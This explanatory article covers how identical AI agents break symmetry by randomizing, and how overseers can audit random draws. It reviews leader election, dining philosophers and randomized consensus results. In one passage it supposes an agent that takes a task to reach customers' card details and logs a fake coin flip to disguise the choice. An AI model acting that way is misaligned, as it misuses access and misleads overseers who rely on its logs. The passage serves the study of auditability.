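# When AI agents must randomize to coordinate, and how overseers can check it

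## Identical agents, random choices and the overseer's problem

Symmetry breaking is any process by which identical agents come to act differently. It is an old topic in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many machines at once. It now also matters for AI agents, programs in which a language model or another trained model chooses actions and carries them out. These agents are often copies of one model, which can be a problem when they have to do different things. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of language-model agents as typically several instances of one model. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) calls it standard for every agent to run a copy of one learned policy.

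Suppose two copies of one agent must each choose one of two tasks, testing a web shop's login page or its payment page. Each task needs exactly one agent. The copies cannot exchange messages, have no names or numbers, and choose at the same moment. Both tasks get done if the copies choose different ones, but if they choose the same one, they collide and the attempt achieves nothing. Patil and colleagues study this situation as the "XOR game", in which two players each pick one of two actions and both score 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match.

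If the agent's rule is "take the first task on the list", both copies go to the login page, and if it is "take the riskier task", both go to the payment page. Any fixed rule for choosing a task from what an agent sees will send both copies to the same task, because they see the same list. Predicting the other copy's choice does not help, because if each expects the other to take the login page, both take the payment page. Memory does not help either, because both copies remember the same collisions. Dana Angluin proved a version of this result for networks of processors in 1980.

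If each copy flips a fair coin, taking login on heads and payment on tails, the copies separate in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so an attempt succeeds half the time. A biased coin does worse, because if each copy takes the login page with probability p, they separate with probability 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Yuan and colleagues prove more generally that when N agents draw independently from one shared distribution over K tasks, the probability that they all land on different tasks is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K). For two agents, this bound is 1/2 with two tasks and 7/8 with eight. To clear eight tasks in the minimum of four steps, two agents must separate at every step, with eight, six, four and finally two tasks left, and the probability that they do so is at most about 0.27.

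Agents that can try again do much better. The two copies separate after two attempts on average, and the probability that they are still colliding after t attempts is 1/2^t.

### Terms, on the same example

The two copies are *symmetric agents* because they have the same program, the same starting state and equivalent views of their surroundings, in which each copy sees itself as "me" and its twin as "the other one". *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) defines a system as symmetric if its members can be permuted without changing its behavior. Symmetry is easy to break by accident. For example, if one copy receives the task list in reverse order, the rule "take the first task" leads the copies to choose different tasks.

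In a *deterministic agent*, the program, state and inputs fix the next action. The coins above are *private randomness*, which each agent draws independently. *Shared random numbers* are draws that all the agents can see and use to decide who does what. If each copy could send one message, it could draw a number and broadcast it, and the copy with the higher number could take the login page. Patil and colleagues build a learning system around such a broadcast. A tie would not settle who takes the page, but with 20-bit numbers a tie happens only about once in a million draws. A single public coin would not be enough, because it gives both copies the same extra input. They stay symmetric until a name or a number of their own distinguishes them.

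Bad rules typically fail in two ways. The rule "wait until the other copy has taken a task, then take what is left" causes a *deadlock*, in which each copy waits for the other forever. The rule "after a collision, switch to the other task" causes a *livelock*, in which the agents keep acting but repeat the same conflict and make no progress. Both copies go to login, then both to payment, then both to login again. A livelock can be harder to notice because the logs fill up with activity.

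Computer scientists sort the requirements on such systems into two classes. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and for agents that flip coins it must hold however the coins land. One example is "the copies never both test the payment page at once", which the shop's software can enforce by refusing both claims when they collide. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as "both pages eventually get tested". Coin flips achieve this with probability one, because an endless run of collisions is possible but has probability zero. However, coin flips alone can't guarantee a deadline. "Both pages get tested within ten attempts" is a safety property, because there is a definite moment at which it fails, and fair coins violate it in one run out of 1,024 on average.

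So far the copies have moved simultaneously, but the order can vary. Whatever decides which agent acts next is called the *scheduler*. If one copy crosses its task off the list before the other reads it, the other finds only one task left and neither needs to flip a coin. But the scheduler may also let both copies read the list before either crosses anything off, and then they collide as before. For this reason, proofs often assume a hostile scheduler, or adversary. Aspnes's *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, which fixes the whole schedule in advance, from an adaptive one, which can adjust the schedule during the run based on the agents' internal states. A method that works against the adaptive adversary also works against the oblivious one.

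### What "random" means in an AI system

People use "random" to mean at least three things when they talk about AI agents, and only one resembles the coin in the example.

The most familiar source of randomness is token sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software then picks one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, and at temperature zero it always does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) classes this sampling as intentional non-determinism. But engineers intend it for generating text, and nobody has set the odds of choosing "login" over "payment". Those odds depend on the scores the model gives the two words. If the probabilities are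 0.9 and 0.1, two copies make different choices in only 18% of attempts. Telling a model to choose evenly may not fix this, since its sampling can still be biased.

In a deliberate draw over actions, a designer decides that the agent will choose by chance at a particular point, with particular probabilities. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a working example, a service that sometimes tries actions at random to learn which ones suit which circumstances. One layer of the software outputs a probability for each action and a separate layer makes the draw, so all the randomness is in one place. The draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value called the *seed*. The service builds each seed from a key for the interaction and an identifier for the application. Anyone with the seed and the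 recorded probabilities can repeat the draw later and get the same action.

If two identical agents start their random number generators from the same seed, they always draw the same values, so they collide every time while appearing to randomize. The service mixes the application's identifier into the seed so that draws in different applications are not correlated.

Accidents of timing also cause variation. A language model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order matters. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. The differences are usually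 far smaller than this, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* calls such effects unintentional, and adds that a service is likely to route successive requests to different processors. Outside the model, a website may respond late, or two messages may arrive in a different order than before.

Timing accidents sometimes lead two identical agents to choose differently, but it would be unwise to rely on them. They have no stated probabilities, and two identical requests in the same batch will usually get the same arithmetic and the same answer, which is the case where the agents need different answers.

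### Why a deliberate draw troubles an overseer

An overseer here is anyone who has to check what agents did, such as a developer running tests, a company that deploys the agents, or an auditor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of auditability that requires authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates them) responsible for keeping the audit trails coherent.

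This can be easy with deterministic software. P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms* quotes a post in which the computer scientist Edward Felten points out that if an algorithm is deterministic and public and all its inputs are known, anyone can run it and compare the results. Felten adds that randomness can make accountability harder. In the two-task example, one copy tests the login page on Monday and the other tests the payment page. When an overseer restarts both copies from the same inputs on Tuesday, they may swap pages or both choose the same one. Neither run is wrong, and the overseer can't use Tuesday's run to confirm what happened on Monday.

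The same difficulty arises in ordinary testing. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a test of an agent may pass in one run and fail in the next even though nobody has changed the system. Testers then have to define correct behavior as a range of behaviors with certain frequencies rather than a single expected output. Automatic policy checks have the same problem. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats a policy as a function of the steps an agent has taken and the step it intends to take next. The same task can lead to different steps on different runs, so the same policy can return different verdicts. *NovaFabric* (2026) argues that because providers change their models over time, running an agent again after an incident is a new experiment rather than a reproduction of the original run.

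A single log can mix all the kinds of randomness. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the personal assistant OpenClaw, reports that when asked to set a reminder, the assistant may create a scheduled job or edit a text file, which leave different traces on the disk. The study attributes such differences to token sampling, small changes in the background material that the software assembles for the model, and outside services whose responses depend on timing.

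A single odd action is harder to interpret than differences between runs. Suppose that testing the payment page gives an agent access to customers' card details, and the log shows that one copy drew tails and took that task. The coin may have come up tails, which the rules permit. The code that makes the draw may be faulty and return tails every time. Or the agent may have chosen the payment page to get the card details and logged a coin flip that never happened. The log entry can be identical in all three cases. It is also very weak evidence of rigging, because a fair coin produces tails half the time and a rigged one always does, so one observation only doubles the odds in favor of rigging. Huo and colleagues make a similar point about failures, which may come from a real defect, sampling, the environment or several of these together. They don't list misconduct, but it belongs there because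 an agent can pass off a deliberate choice as the result of a lottery.

According to a London School of Economics blog post, a computer scientist who reads a lottery's code can confirm that it calls for a random selection. But the reader cannot confirm how the draw was made without access to the surroundings from which the machine draws its randomness, such as the time of day. The Hot Lotto fraud in the United States exploited this sort of gap. Eddie Tipton, then information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, used a rootkit (software that hides its own presence on a computer) to rig the game's random number generator and win the jackpot, according to the technology news site Verdict. The winning ticket alone did not look suspicious, because somebody has to win a jackpot.

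Token sampling and timing accidents also make runs differ, but a deliberate random draw is authorized. An agent that is supposed to flip coins can legitimately explain a choice by saying "the coin came up that way", and it can use the same explanation to disguise a choice it made for other reasons. However, a deliberate draw happens at a known place with known probabilities, so an overseer can at least demand a record of it, which isn't possible for a fluctuation in server load.

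### The positions to weigh

One position is that agents should randomize. In the example, where the copies have no names and exchange no messages, nothing else works, and the only preparation needed is to give each copy its own source of randomness. The drawbacks are the failed attempts and the overseer's difficulty with the log. Yuan and colleagues also object that randomizing can separate agents when they should choose the same task. If a task needs both copies at once and each flips a fair coin, they meet only half the time, whereas the rule "take the first task" would have brought them together every time.

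The opposing view is that designers should remove the symmetry. If the copies are numbered, "copy 1 takes the first task, copy 2 the second" is a deterministic rule that an overseer can check by running it. Yuan and colleagues remove the symmetry by giving each agent a public role, such as Leader or Follower, and having it work out from the shared situation which part of the work falls to that role. Patil and colleagues reply that in a fully decentralized team of identical agents, agreeing on who goes first is the same problem again. This reply is strong for such a team but weaker where a single program launches all the agents and could number them at launch.

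A third position is that agents should randomize using shared draws that an outsider can verify, instead of private ones. The numbers might come from a broadcast among the agents or from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes large unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. Verdict warns that a beacon with a single source is open to abuse. This position can be combined with the second one. For example, two numbered agents can let a published number decide which of them gets the payment page today.

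## Why identical deterministic agents cannot take different roles

The two copies in the task example move at the same moment and exchange no messages, but letting them communicate would not necessarily solve their problem. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that in many networks, identical deterministic processors cannot take different roles, however many messages they send and however long they run.

The result concerns leader election, in which every processor in a network must eventually decide whether it is the leader, and exactly one must decide that it is. Boldi, Shammah and colleagues point out in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* that a leader can count the processors and give each one a unique identifier. Conversely, processors that already have unique identifiers can elect the one with the smallest. If processors without identifiers can elect a leader, they can therefore divide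 up any other roles too.

The usual setting is a ring, in which each processor exchanges messages only with its two neighbors. All the processors run the same program from the same starting state, and none has an identifier. A course chapter, *Leader Election*, proves the impossibility by induction over rounds. In each round, every processor sends and receives messages, then computes its next state.

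All the processors start in the same state. Because their program is deterministic, whenever they begin a round in the same state, each sends the same clockwise message as the others and the same counterclockwise message as the others. Each then receives the same two messages and computes the same next state, so they remain in the same state after every round. If one processor ever declares itself the leader, all the others do so in the same round.

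The proof holds however much memory and computing power the processors have, and however long their messages are. It also holds if the processors know the size of the ring and agree on which way is clockwise. The same argument applies to copies of a language model that debate who should lead. If the copies are deterministic and have equivalent views, each one sends the same arguments that it receives, so they all insist or all give way. Irregular message delays do not help either, because an algorithm that has to work under every timing must also work when all messages take equally long.

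### Conditions the proof depends on

The proof works only if the processors have identical programs and starting states and the network is symmetric. If one processor starts with a 1 in its memory where the others have a 0, the rule "lead if you have a 1" makes that processor the leader.

A star-shaped network lacks this symmetry because one processor sits at the center, linked to all the others, and the outer processors have no other links. With three or more processors, the rule "lead if you have more than one neighbor" elects the center without any messages, even though every processor runs the same program from the same state. If the center can tell its links apart, it can then give each outer processor a different number.

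*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* gives the general rule that equivalent processors stay in the same state forever if they start in the same state and all move in step. Two processors are equivalent if they run the same code and each neighbor of one corresponds to an equivalent neighbor of the other. In a star, the outer processors are equivalent to each other but not to the center. In a complete network, where every processor is linked to every other, all processors are equivalent, as in the ring.

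Boldi and colleagues draw a network in which no deterministic algorithm can elect a leader, even though one processor has a unique position. Each processor gets information about the network only through its neighbors, which get it through theirs, and processors in different positions can receive exactly the same information.

Timing can also break symmetry. Boldi and colleagues consider a scheduler that activates one processor at a time and lets it read its neighbors' current states. Two linked processors can then elect a leader, because whichever moves first can claim the role before the other reads its state. This fails in a ring of four, where the scheduler can activate processors 1 and 3, which are not neighbors, and then 2 and 4. Processor 3 cannot see that processor 1 has already moved, so opposite processors match after each pair of moves. A similar schedule prevents election in any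 ring whose size is composite, but Burns and Pachl found a deterministic election algorithm for rings of prime size. Their algorithm relies on processors never acting simultaneously, so the scheduler breaks the symmetry in place of randomness. Crashes are a separate problem, because they can prevent agreement even among processors that have names.

The induction does not apply to agents that flip coins, but here too coin flips cannot guarantee a leader by a fixed deadline. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* gives the general reason. If a randomized algorithm always elected a leader within, say, 100 rounds, it would do so even when every processor got the same sequence of coin flips. Writing that sequence into the program would produce a deterministic algorithm that elects a leader, which is impossible.

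### The dining philosophers

Identical agents compete for resources more often than for a title. The standard model of this is Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, which researchers now also use to test language models. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors. Each philosopher thinks, occasionally gets hungry, and needs both adjacent forks to eat. A philosopher can lift only one fork at a time and cannot take a fork from a neighbor's hand. Each fork stands for something that only one program can use at a time, such as a file that an agent must lock before editing.

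Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, looked for a solution with no central memory or coordinator. All the philosophers run the same program from the same starting state, and each fork is a memory cell that only the two philosophers beside it can read or change. Lehmann and Rabin had in mind large numbers of very simple processors, perhaps too simple to remember an identification number.

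They call a system deadlock-free if, whenever any philosopher is hungry, some philosopher eventually eats. This rules out livelock as well as deadlock. A system is lockout-free if every hungry philosopher eventually eats. The scheduler may be an adaptive adversary, whose choices can depend on past random draws but not future ones, but it must keep activating every philosopher.

Their first theorem is that no deterministic system under these conditions is deadlock-free. The scheduler in the proof goes around the table repeatedly, activating each philosopher for a single action per round. If the table is symmetric when a round begins, it is symmetric again when the round ends. Suppose that everyone's next action is to lift the left fork. Each philosopher lifts a different fork, so at the end of the round they all hold a left fork. Any other action also preserves the symmetry, because an action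 involves at most one fork and all the philosophers reach in the same direction. If one philosopher ever got to eat, all of them would be holding two forks by the end of that round, which is impossible because there are only as many forks as philosophers.

Activating one philosopher at a time therefore doesn't help here, even though it helps two linked processors that can read each other's states. If every philosopher follows the rule "take the left fork, then wait for the right one", they all wait forever. If they instead put the left fork down and try again, they all lift and drop their forks in unison.

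Nissim Francez and Michael Rodeh had proposed a deterministic solution that seemed to contradict the theorem. They wrote it in CSP, a language for programs that communicate with each other. Lehmann and Rabin answered that CSP itself cannot run on a truly distributed system without random draws. The randomness was in the implementation of CSP, where a reader of the philosophers' program would not see it.

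### Drawing a fork at random

Lehmann and Rabin add one random choice. Each philosopher follows these steps:

1. Think until hungry.
2. Draw left or right, with equal probability.
3. Wait until the fork on that side is on the table, then lift it.
4. Check the other fork. If it is on the table, lift it too. If it is not, put down the first fork and go back to step 2.
5. Eat, put down both forks one at a time in either order, and go back to step 1.

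A philosopher may wait for a first fork but never holds one fork while waiting for another. This prevents a circle of philosophers who each hold the fork the next one needs. The random draw deals with the livelock.

Suppose five philosophers get hungry together and move in lockstep. The probability that they all draw left is 1/32, and the same is true for right, so they all draw the same side with probability 1/16. In that case each lifts a fork, finds the other one gone, puts the first one down and draws again. The probability of two such failures in a row is 1/256, and of five in a row about one in a million.

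Any mixed result lets somebody eat. For example, suppose the philosophers are numbered so that each one's right-hand neighbor has the next number, and philosophers 1 to 5 draw left, right, right, left, left. Philosophers 3 and 4 want the same fork, so one of them has to wait. Philosophers 1 and 2 reach away from each other, leaving the fork between them on the table. Philosopher 1 checks it first, takes it and eats.

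A hostile scheduler would not keep the philosophers in lockstep, so it may be able to delay the first meal longer than in these figures. Lehmann and Rabin prove that deadlock has probability zero even under such a scheduler. They omit the proofs of their intermediate steps, but readers can reconstruct the reasoning.

Suppose somebody is hungry and nobody ever eats again. Then all the philosophers must keep lifting forks forever. If Plato kept lifting forks but his right-hand neighbor Aristotle stopped, Aristotle would no longer take the fork between them, and Plato would eat the next time he drew left and got his left fork. They cannot all stop either, because nobody holds one fork while waiting for another, so a fork that a philosopher is waiting for always returns to the table. Everybody therefore keeps drawing. With probability one, the draws keep producing a pair in which one philosopher's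 latest draw is left and his right-hand neighbor's is right.

Each philosopher in this pair goes for the outer fork first, and the fork between them is the second choice of both. Whichever checks it first finds it on the table and eats. The scheduler can delay one of them, but then the other checks first. The only complication is that one of them may already have found the middle fork gone and be about to draw again. That philosopher draws the outer side again with probability 1/2, and the scheduler has no access to the result in advance. So each time such a pair appears, one of them eats soon afterward with probability at least 1/2. A run without meals would need this to fail infinitely many times, which has probability zero.

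Arguments of this kind go wrong easily. Lehmann and Rabin describe their own proof as "only the last one in a sequence of incorrect proofs", and say they hope it is correct. Lynch, Saias and Segala give an example of how such errors arise in *Proving Time Bounds for Randomized Distributed Algorithms*. Processes P and Q each have a fair coin. If both always flip, P gets heads and Q gets tails a quarter of the time. But if the scheduler sees P's coin and lets Q flip only when P gets heads, this outcome occurs in half of the runs in which both flip. An overseer who examined only those runs would find that P's coin always came up heads, even though it is fair.

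Lynch and colleagues also bounded how long the philosophers' algorithm takes to let somebody eat. They assume that no philosopher waits more than one unit of time between steps. Once somebody is hungry, somebody eats within 13 units with probability at least 1/8, and the expected wait is at most 63 units. These bounds hold for a table of any size, even when the scheduler can use the full history of past steps. Other researchers have since used software to check the algorithm's guarantees.

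Lehmann and Rabin end by writing that the prevailing view of programming was that programs must behave reproducibly to be debugged, and that a reliable system needs reproducible parts. Their dining philosophers form a reliable system even though no philosopher's behavior is reproducible. But they guarantee only that somebody eats, and they don't discuss how an outsider could check afterward that a particular philosopher drew fairly.

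### Starvation and crowded tables

The algorithm prevents deadlock but does not guarantee that every hungry philosopher eventually eats. Lehmann and Rabin show that a hostile scheduler can starve all but one of the philosophers with probability one. The scheduler can, for instance, wake a philosopher only when one of his neighbors is eating. This works because the algorithm lets a philosopher who has just eaten take a fork again while a hungry neighbor is still waiting for it.

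In their second algorithm, a philosopher may not lift a first fork if the neighbor who shares it is hungry and the philosopher was the last of the two to eat. To make this check possible, each philosopher keeps a signal on from getting hungry until after eating, and each fork carries a record of which neighbor ate last. With this rule, every hungry philosopher eventually eats with probability one. The rule requires some extra shared memory, and the philosophers still need to flip coins.

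Both algorithms depend on how the philosophers and forks are arranged. In *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (2001), Herescu and Palamidessi allowed any number of philosophers to share a fork, as many programs might share one database. Each philosopher still needs two particular forks. In their main example, six philosophers share three forks, and a hostile scheduler can stop the first algorithm completely.

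The scheduler exploits the philosophers' persistence. It repeatedly activates a single philosopher. Whenever that philosopher draws a free fork, the other fork is taken, so the philosopher puts the first one down and draws again. Eventually the philosopher draws a fork that somebody else is holding and has to wait for it. The scheduler then moves on to the next philosopher. By repeating this in the right order, it returns the table to the same pattern, with the philosophers in different places, without anyone having eaten.

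The scheduler cannot activate one philosopher indefinitely, because everyone must get a turn. Herescu and Palamidessi therefore cap the number of consecutive activations and raise the cap with each cycle. The scheduler can then fail in any given cycle, but the chance of failure shrinks fast enough that it still blocks the table forever with probability at least 1/16.

This happens in more than one layout. Under the first algorithm, the philosophers on a ring may never eat if even one of their forks has a third user. The courteous algorithm still works in that case, but it can fail when a third path connects two forks on the ring. When it does, nobody on the ring or the extra path eats.

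Herescu and Palamidessi propose a different use of randomness. Each fork carries a number, which starts at zero. A hungry philosopher tries to pick up the fork with the higher number first. If both forks have the same number, the philosopher lifts one and gives it a new number, drawn at random from 1 to m, where m is at least the number of forks. Once neighboring forks around every cycle have different numbers, the philosophers are following a fixed order, and the scheduler can no longer keep them all from eating. On any layout, somebody then eats with probability one, and a courteous version of the algorithm ensures that everybody does. A larger m makes equal numbers less likely. Three forks all get different numbers with probability 2/9 if m is 3, and with probability 0.97 if m is 100. The random draws create the differences that the philosophers lacked at the start, and a deterministic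 rule then uses those differences to decide which fork each philosopher picks up first.

### Electing a leader by chance

Randomness also solves Angluin's original problem, provided the processors know how many of them there are. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, give an algorithm for a ring of n processors that share a clock. It runs in phases of n time steps. All the processors start out active, and in each phase every active processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/k, where k is the number of active processors. Every candidate sends a one-bit message, called a pebble, around the ring. All the processors count the pebbles that pass, so by the end of the phase they know the number of candidates.

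If a phase produces one candidate, that processor becomes the leader. If it produces several, only they stay active for the next phase, and if it produces none, the same processors try again. With five processors, the first phase produces exactly one candidate 41% of the time, none 33% of the time and several 26% of the time. The expected number of phases is below 2.72 for any ring size and approaches 2.44 as the ring grows. With two processors, the expected number is two, as in the two-task example.

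The processors use n to set the first probability, to detect when the pebbles have gone all the way around, and to check the result. In a version without a shared clock, the active processors flip coins and pass the results along. A processor drops out if it flips 0 and the active processor before it flips 1, so at least one always survives. After a set number of flips, each survivor sends a counter around the ring to check whether it is the only one left. If it is not, the election starts again. The algorithm can therefore never stop with two leaders. It could run forever, but the probability of that is zero.

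If the processors do not know n, the number of processors in the ring, this check is impossible. *Leader Election* gives the example of rings of three and six. In a ring of six, each processor may happen to draw the same random bits as the one opposite it. Each processor then receives exactly the messages it would receive in a ring of three, so two opposite processors both conclude that they have won.

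In a large enough ring, such coincidences become almost certain. Itai and Rodeh prove this for algorithms that compute the ring's size. Suppose that an algorithm always halts and sometimes gets the right answer on a ring of n processors. Then some successful run has a positive probability. Build a huge ring out of many copies of the small one. In the time that the run takes, information can travel only a limited distance, so the huge ring contains many separate stretches that cannot influence one another. In each stretch, there is a small but fixed probability that the random draws repeat those of the successful run. When they do, a processor there halts and wrongly reports that the ring has n members. If that probability is one in a million and there are ten million stretches, at least one processor makes the mistake with probability 99.995%.

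The same limit applies to leader election, because a leader can find the ring's size by sending a message around it. No algorithm can elect a leader on rings of every size while always halting and keeping its probability of error below a fixed level.

Itai and Rodeh show that the processors can elect a leader without error if they have partial knowledge of the ring's size, namely a number N such that the ring has at least N but fewer than 2N members. The range cannot include 2N, because a ring of that size may behave like two copies of a ring of N. Without such a range, the processors can still settle on a size that is very probably right, but they can't tell when they have finished. An outside observer who can inspect every link can see that the messages have stopped, so in this respect an overseer may know more than the agents do.

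*Non-Uniform Content-Oblivious Leader Election on Oriented Asynchronous Rings* (Chalopin, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit in rings where an adversary may corrupt the contents of every message, so that only its arrival carries information. Nameless processors that know nothing about the ring's size cannot both elect a leader and halt. If they know an upper bound U on the size, however loose, a randomized algorithm halts and succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/U^c, where the designer can make c as large as desired.

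Even complete knowledge of the network is sometimes not enough to elect a leader reliably. *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (Chang, Chen and Zhou, 2025) considers the same contentless messages on networks made of two mirror-image halves joined by a single link. It proves that no randomized algorithm that halts can elect a leader among nameless processors on such a network with probability above 1/2. The simplest case is two processors joined by one link. If each flips a coin to decide whether to lead, there is exactly one leader half the time, and no algorithm that halts can do better. The two copies in the task example can keep trying until they separate because they find out when they have collided, but these two processors have no reliable way to find out whether they made the same choice.

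## Why agreement can fail when an agent may crash

The agents so far had to act differently, but often a group has to make the same choice. Suppose three agents have tested the web shop and must decide together whether to release the new version. Each starts with its own view, 1 for "release" or 0 for "hold", and they exchange messages until they reach a common answer. Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists three requirements. All processes (running programs) that decide must choose the same value, that value must be some process's input, and every process that has not failed must eventually decide. The first two are safety properties, and the third is a liveness property. A process cannot take back a decision.

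If the agents have names, they can agree by all adopting agent 1's view, as long as agent 1 doesn't crash before sending it. If it does, the others wait forever. They could give up after a while and follow agent 2, but agent 1 may only be slow, and it may release the new version just as the others decide to hold it.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1982) that no deterministic protocol avoids this dilemma. Angluin's theorem concerns identical processors that never fail, but this result holds even if the processes have unique names, different programs and different inputs. It holds because no process can tell whether another has crashed or is running very slowly.

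The other assumptions make agreement easier. Every message eventually arrives, unaltered and exactly once, and at most one process stops. However, the system is asynchronous, so there is no limit on how slowly a process may run or how late a message may arrive, and the processes have no synchronized clocks. Under these conditions, any deterministic protocol that can produce either answer, and never produces conflicting decisions, has a possible run in which no process ever decides.

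### How a scheduler keeps the agents undecided

A situation is undecided if both answers are still possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive. Fischer and colleagues first show that some starting situation is undecided. If all three agents start with 0, the answer must be 0, and if all start with 1, it must be 1. Changing one input at a time leads from 000 to 001, 011 and 111. If every start fixed the answer in advance, the answer would have to flip somewhere along this line, say between 001 and 011. These two starts differ only in agent 2's input. If agent 2 crashes before doing anything, agents 1 and 3 must decide without it, because the protocol has to survive one crash. They cannot tell the two starts apart, so they give the same answer in both, which contradicts the assumption that the answer flips.

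Next, we show that the scheduler can deliver any waiting message and still leave the answer undecided, if it may deliver others first. Suppose this is false for some message m addressed to agent 2. Then delivering m always settles the answer, but which answer it settles depends on what happened earlier. So there must be a single event e such that the answer is 0 if m arrives just before e, and 1 if m arrives just after.

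If e happens at an agent other than agent 2, the order cannot matter, because each agent handles its own message and ends up in the same state either way. If e also happens at agent 2, the scheduler can pause agent 2 before both events. Agents 1 and 3 must then decide without it, since it may have crashed. But agent 2 is only paused, and when it resumes, the order of its two events is still supposed to determine the answer, which the others have already chosen. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the scheduler can always deliver m without settling the answer.

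The scheduler now serves the agents in rotation. At each turn, it first makes whatever other deliveries are needed to keep the situation undecided, then delivers the oldest message waiting for that agent. No agent crashes and every message arrives, but the agents never decide because their protocol has to allow for a possible crash.

The theorem does not apply if all crashes happen before the start. For that case, Fischer and colleagues give a deterministic protocol that works as long as a majority of the processes are alive. Each process waits for messages from enough others to form a majority with itself, then sends everyone a list of the processes it received messages from. All live processes use these lists to work out the same core group and apply a fixed rule to its inputs.

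### Flipping coins when nobody sees a majority

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, solved the problem with coin flips. Earlier problems that random choice could solve but deterministic rules could not, such as the dining philosophers, required the processes to be symmetric. Ben-Or's was the first example without that requirement.

The protocol works for N processes of which up to t may crash, provided that N is greater than 2t. Each process has a preference, which is initially its input. In each round it does the following:

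1. Send its preference to all the processes, including itself.
2. Wait for N − t preferences. If more than N/2 of them are for the same value v, send everybody a proposal for v. Otherwise, send everybody a blank.
3. Wait for N − t of these second messages. If more than t of them propose v, decide v. If at least one proposes v, adopt v as the new preference. If all are blank, flip a fair coin to choose the new preference.
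4. Go to the next round.

A process waits for at most N − t messages, so t crashes cannot block it. Two values cannot both have a majority in one round, so all proposals in that round are for the same value. If one process receives more than t proposals for v, every other process receives at least one of them, because it misses at most t messages. The others all adopt v and decide it in the next round.

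Suppose the three agents start with 0, 1 and 1, and one of them may crash. Each waits for two messages. If agents 2 and 3 hear from each other, they both propose 1, and any agent that receives both proposals decides 1. But the scheduler can arrange for every agent to see one 0 and one 1. All the proposals are then blank, and all three agents flip coins. All three coins match with probability 1/4, and if they don't, the scheduler can arrange the messages the same way again. The scheduler can therefore delay the agents for four rounds on average.

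Larger groups can take much longer to agree. With 15 agents, of which up to seven may crash, each agent waits for eight messages and proposes a value only if all eight agree. If even one agent dissents, the scheduler can block every proposal by including the dissenter's message among the eight that each agent receives. The agents then flip coins, and all 15 coins match only once in 16,384 rounds on average.

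Ben-Or acknowledged that the number of rounds may be exponential, but proved that the average stays constant if t grows no faster than the square root of N. When many processes flip fair coins, one side typically wins by about the square root of N, and a scheduler that can hold back only a few messages cannot hide that majority. For the general case, Aguilera and Toueg (2012) published what they believe is the first full proof against a scheduler that sees everything, in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*. In every pair of rounds, some sequence of at most 2N coin flips defeats the scheduler. That sequence comes up with probability at least 1/2^(2N), so the expected number of rounds is at most of the order of 2^(2N).

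As in leader election, coin flips guarantee that the processes decide with probability one, but not by any deadline. Aspnes explains that researchers relax only the liveness requirement because ruling out conflicting decisions with probability one is the same as ruling them out entirely. Any conflict would occur after finitely many flips, so it would have a positive probability.

The limit N > 2t also applies to every other protocol for this setting. If half the processes may crash, the scheduler can delay all messages between two halves of the group, and each half must proceed as if the other had crashed. Malicious processes, called Byzantine, are harder to tolerate because they can send any message to any process. Ben-Or's protocol for Byzantine processes needs N > 5t, and later protocols need only N > 3t.

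### One coin for everybody

Private coins are slow because many of them have to match. A common coin gives every process the same random bit. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a research blog, calls a common coin perfect if it is uniformly distributed in each round and nobody can predict it before the round ends. If the scheduler cannot read the messages, a perfect coin matches the majority value, when there is one, at least half the time. So all the processes have the same preference after two rounds on average, and decide in the next. This holds for any number of processes, including the 15 agents that needed thousands of rounds with private coins.

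According to Aspnes, Rabin's original version of the common coin in 1983 used digital signatures and a trusted dealer, and later researchers found ways for the processes to produce the coin themselves.

However, Aguilera and Toueg show that when a third or more of the processes may crash, replacing the private coins in Ben-Or's protocol with a perfect common coin can prevent the protocol from ever finishing. Their scheduler sees everything that has happened so far. With three agents that start with 0, 1 and 1, it needs only the first coin to come up 0 to keep the protocol from finishing.

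From then on, each round begins with two agents with opposite preferences, while the scheduler holds the third back in the previous round. The scheduler lets one of the two flip the coin, which reveals the result any other agent would get, say 0. It then lets the third agent finish its earlier round so that it prefers 1. That creates a majority for 1, and the scheduler chooses which agents see it. One agent leaves the round with the coin's 0, another leaves with the majority's 1, and the scheduler holds the last one back. The next round starts in the same position, so with probability at least 1/2 the agents never decide.

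Private coins prevent this, because one agent's flip reveals nothing about the next agent's. A slightly imperfect common coin does not help much. If agents get different bits with probability ε, the expected number of rounds is at least proportional to 1/ε, so the wait grows as mismatches become rarer. Aguilera and Toueg suggest fixing the value that agents can adopt in a round before revealing that round's coin.

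### Clocks, failure detectors and Raft

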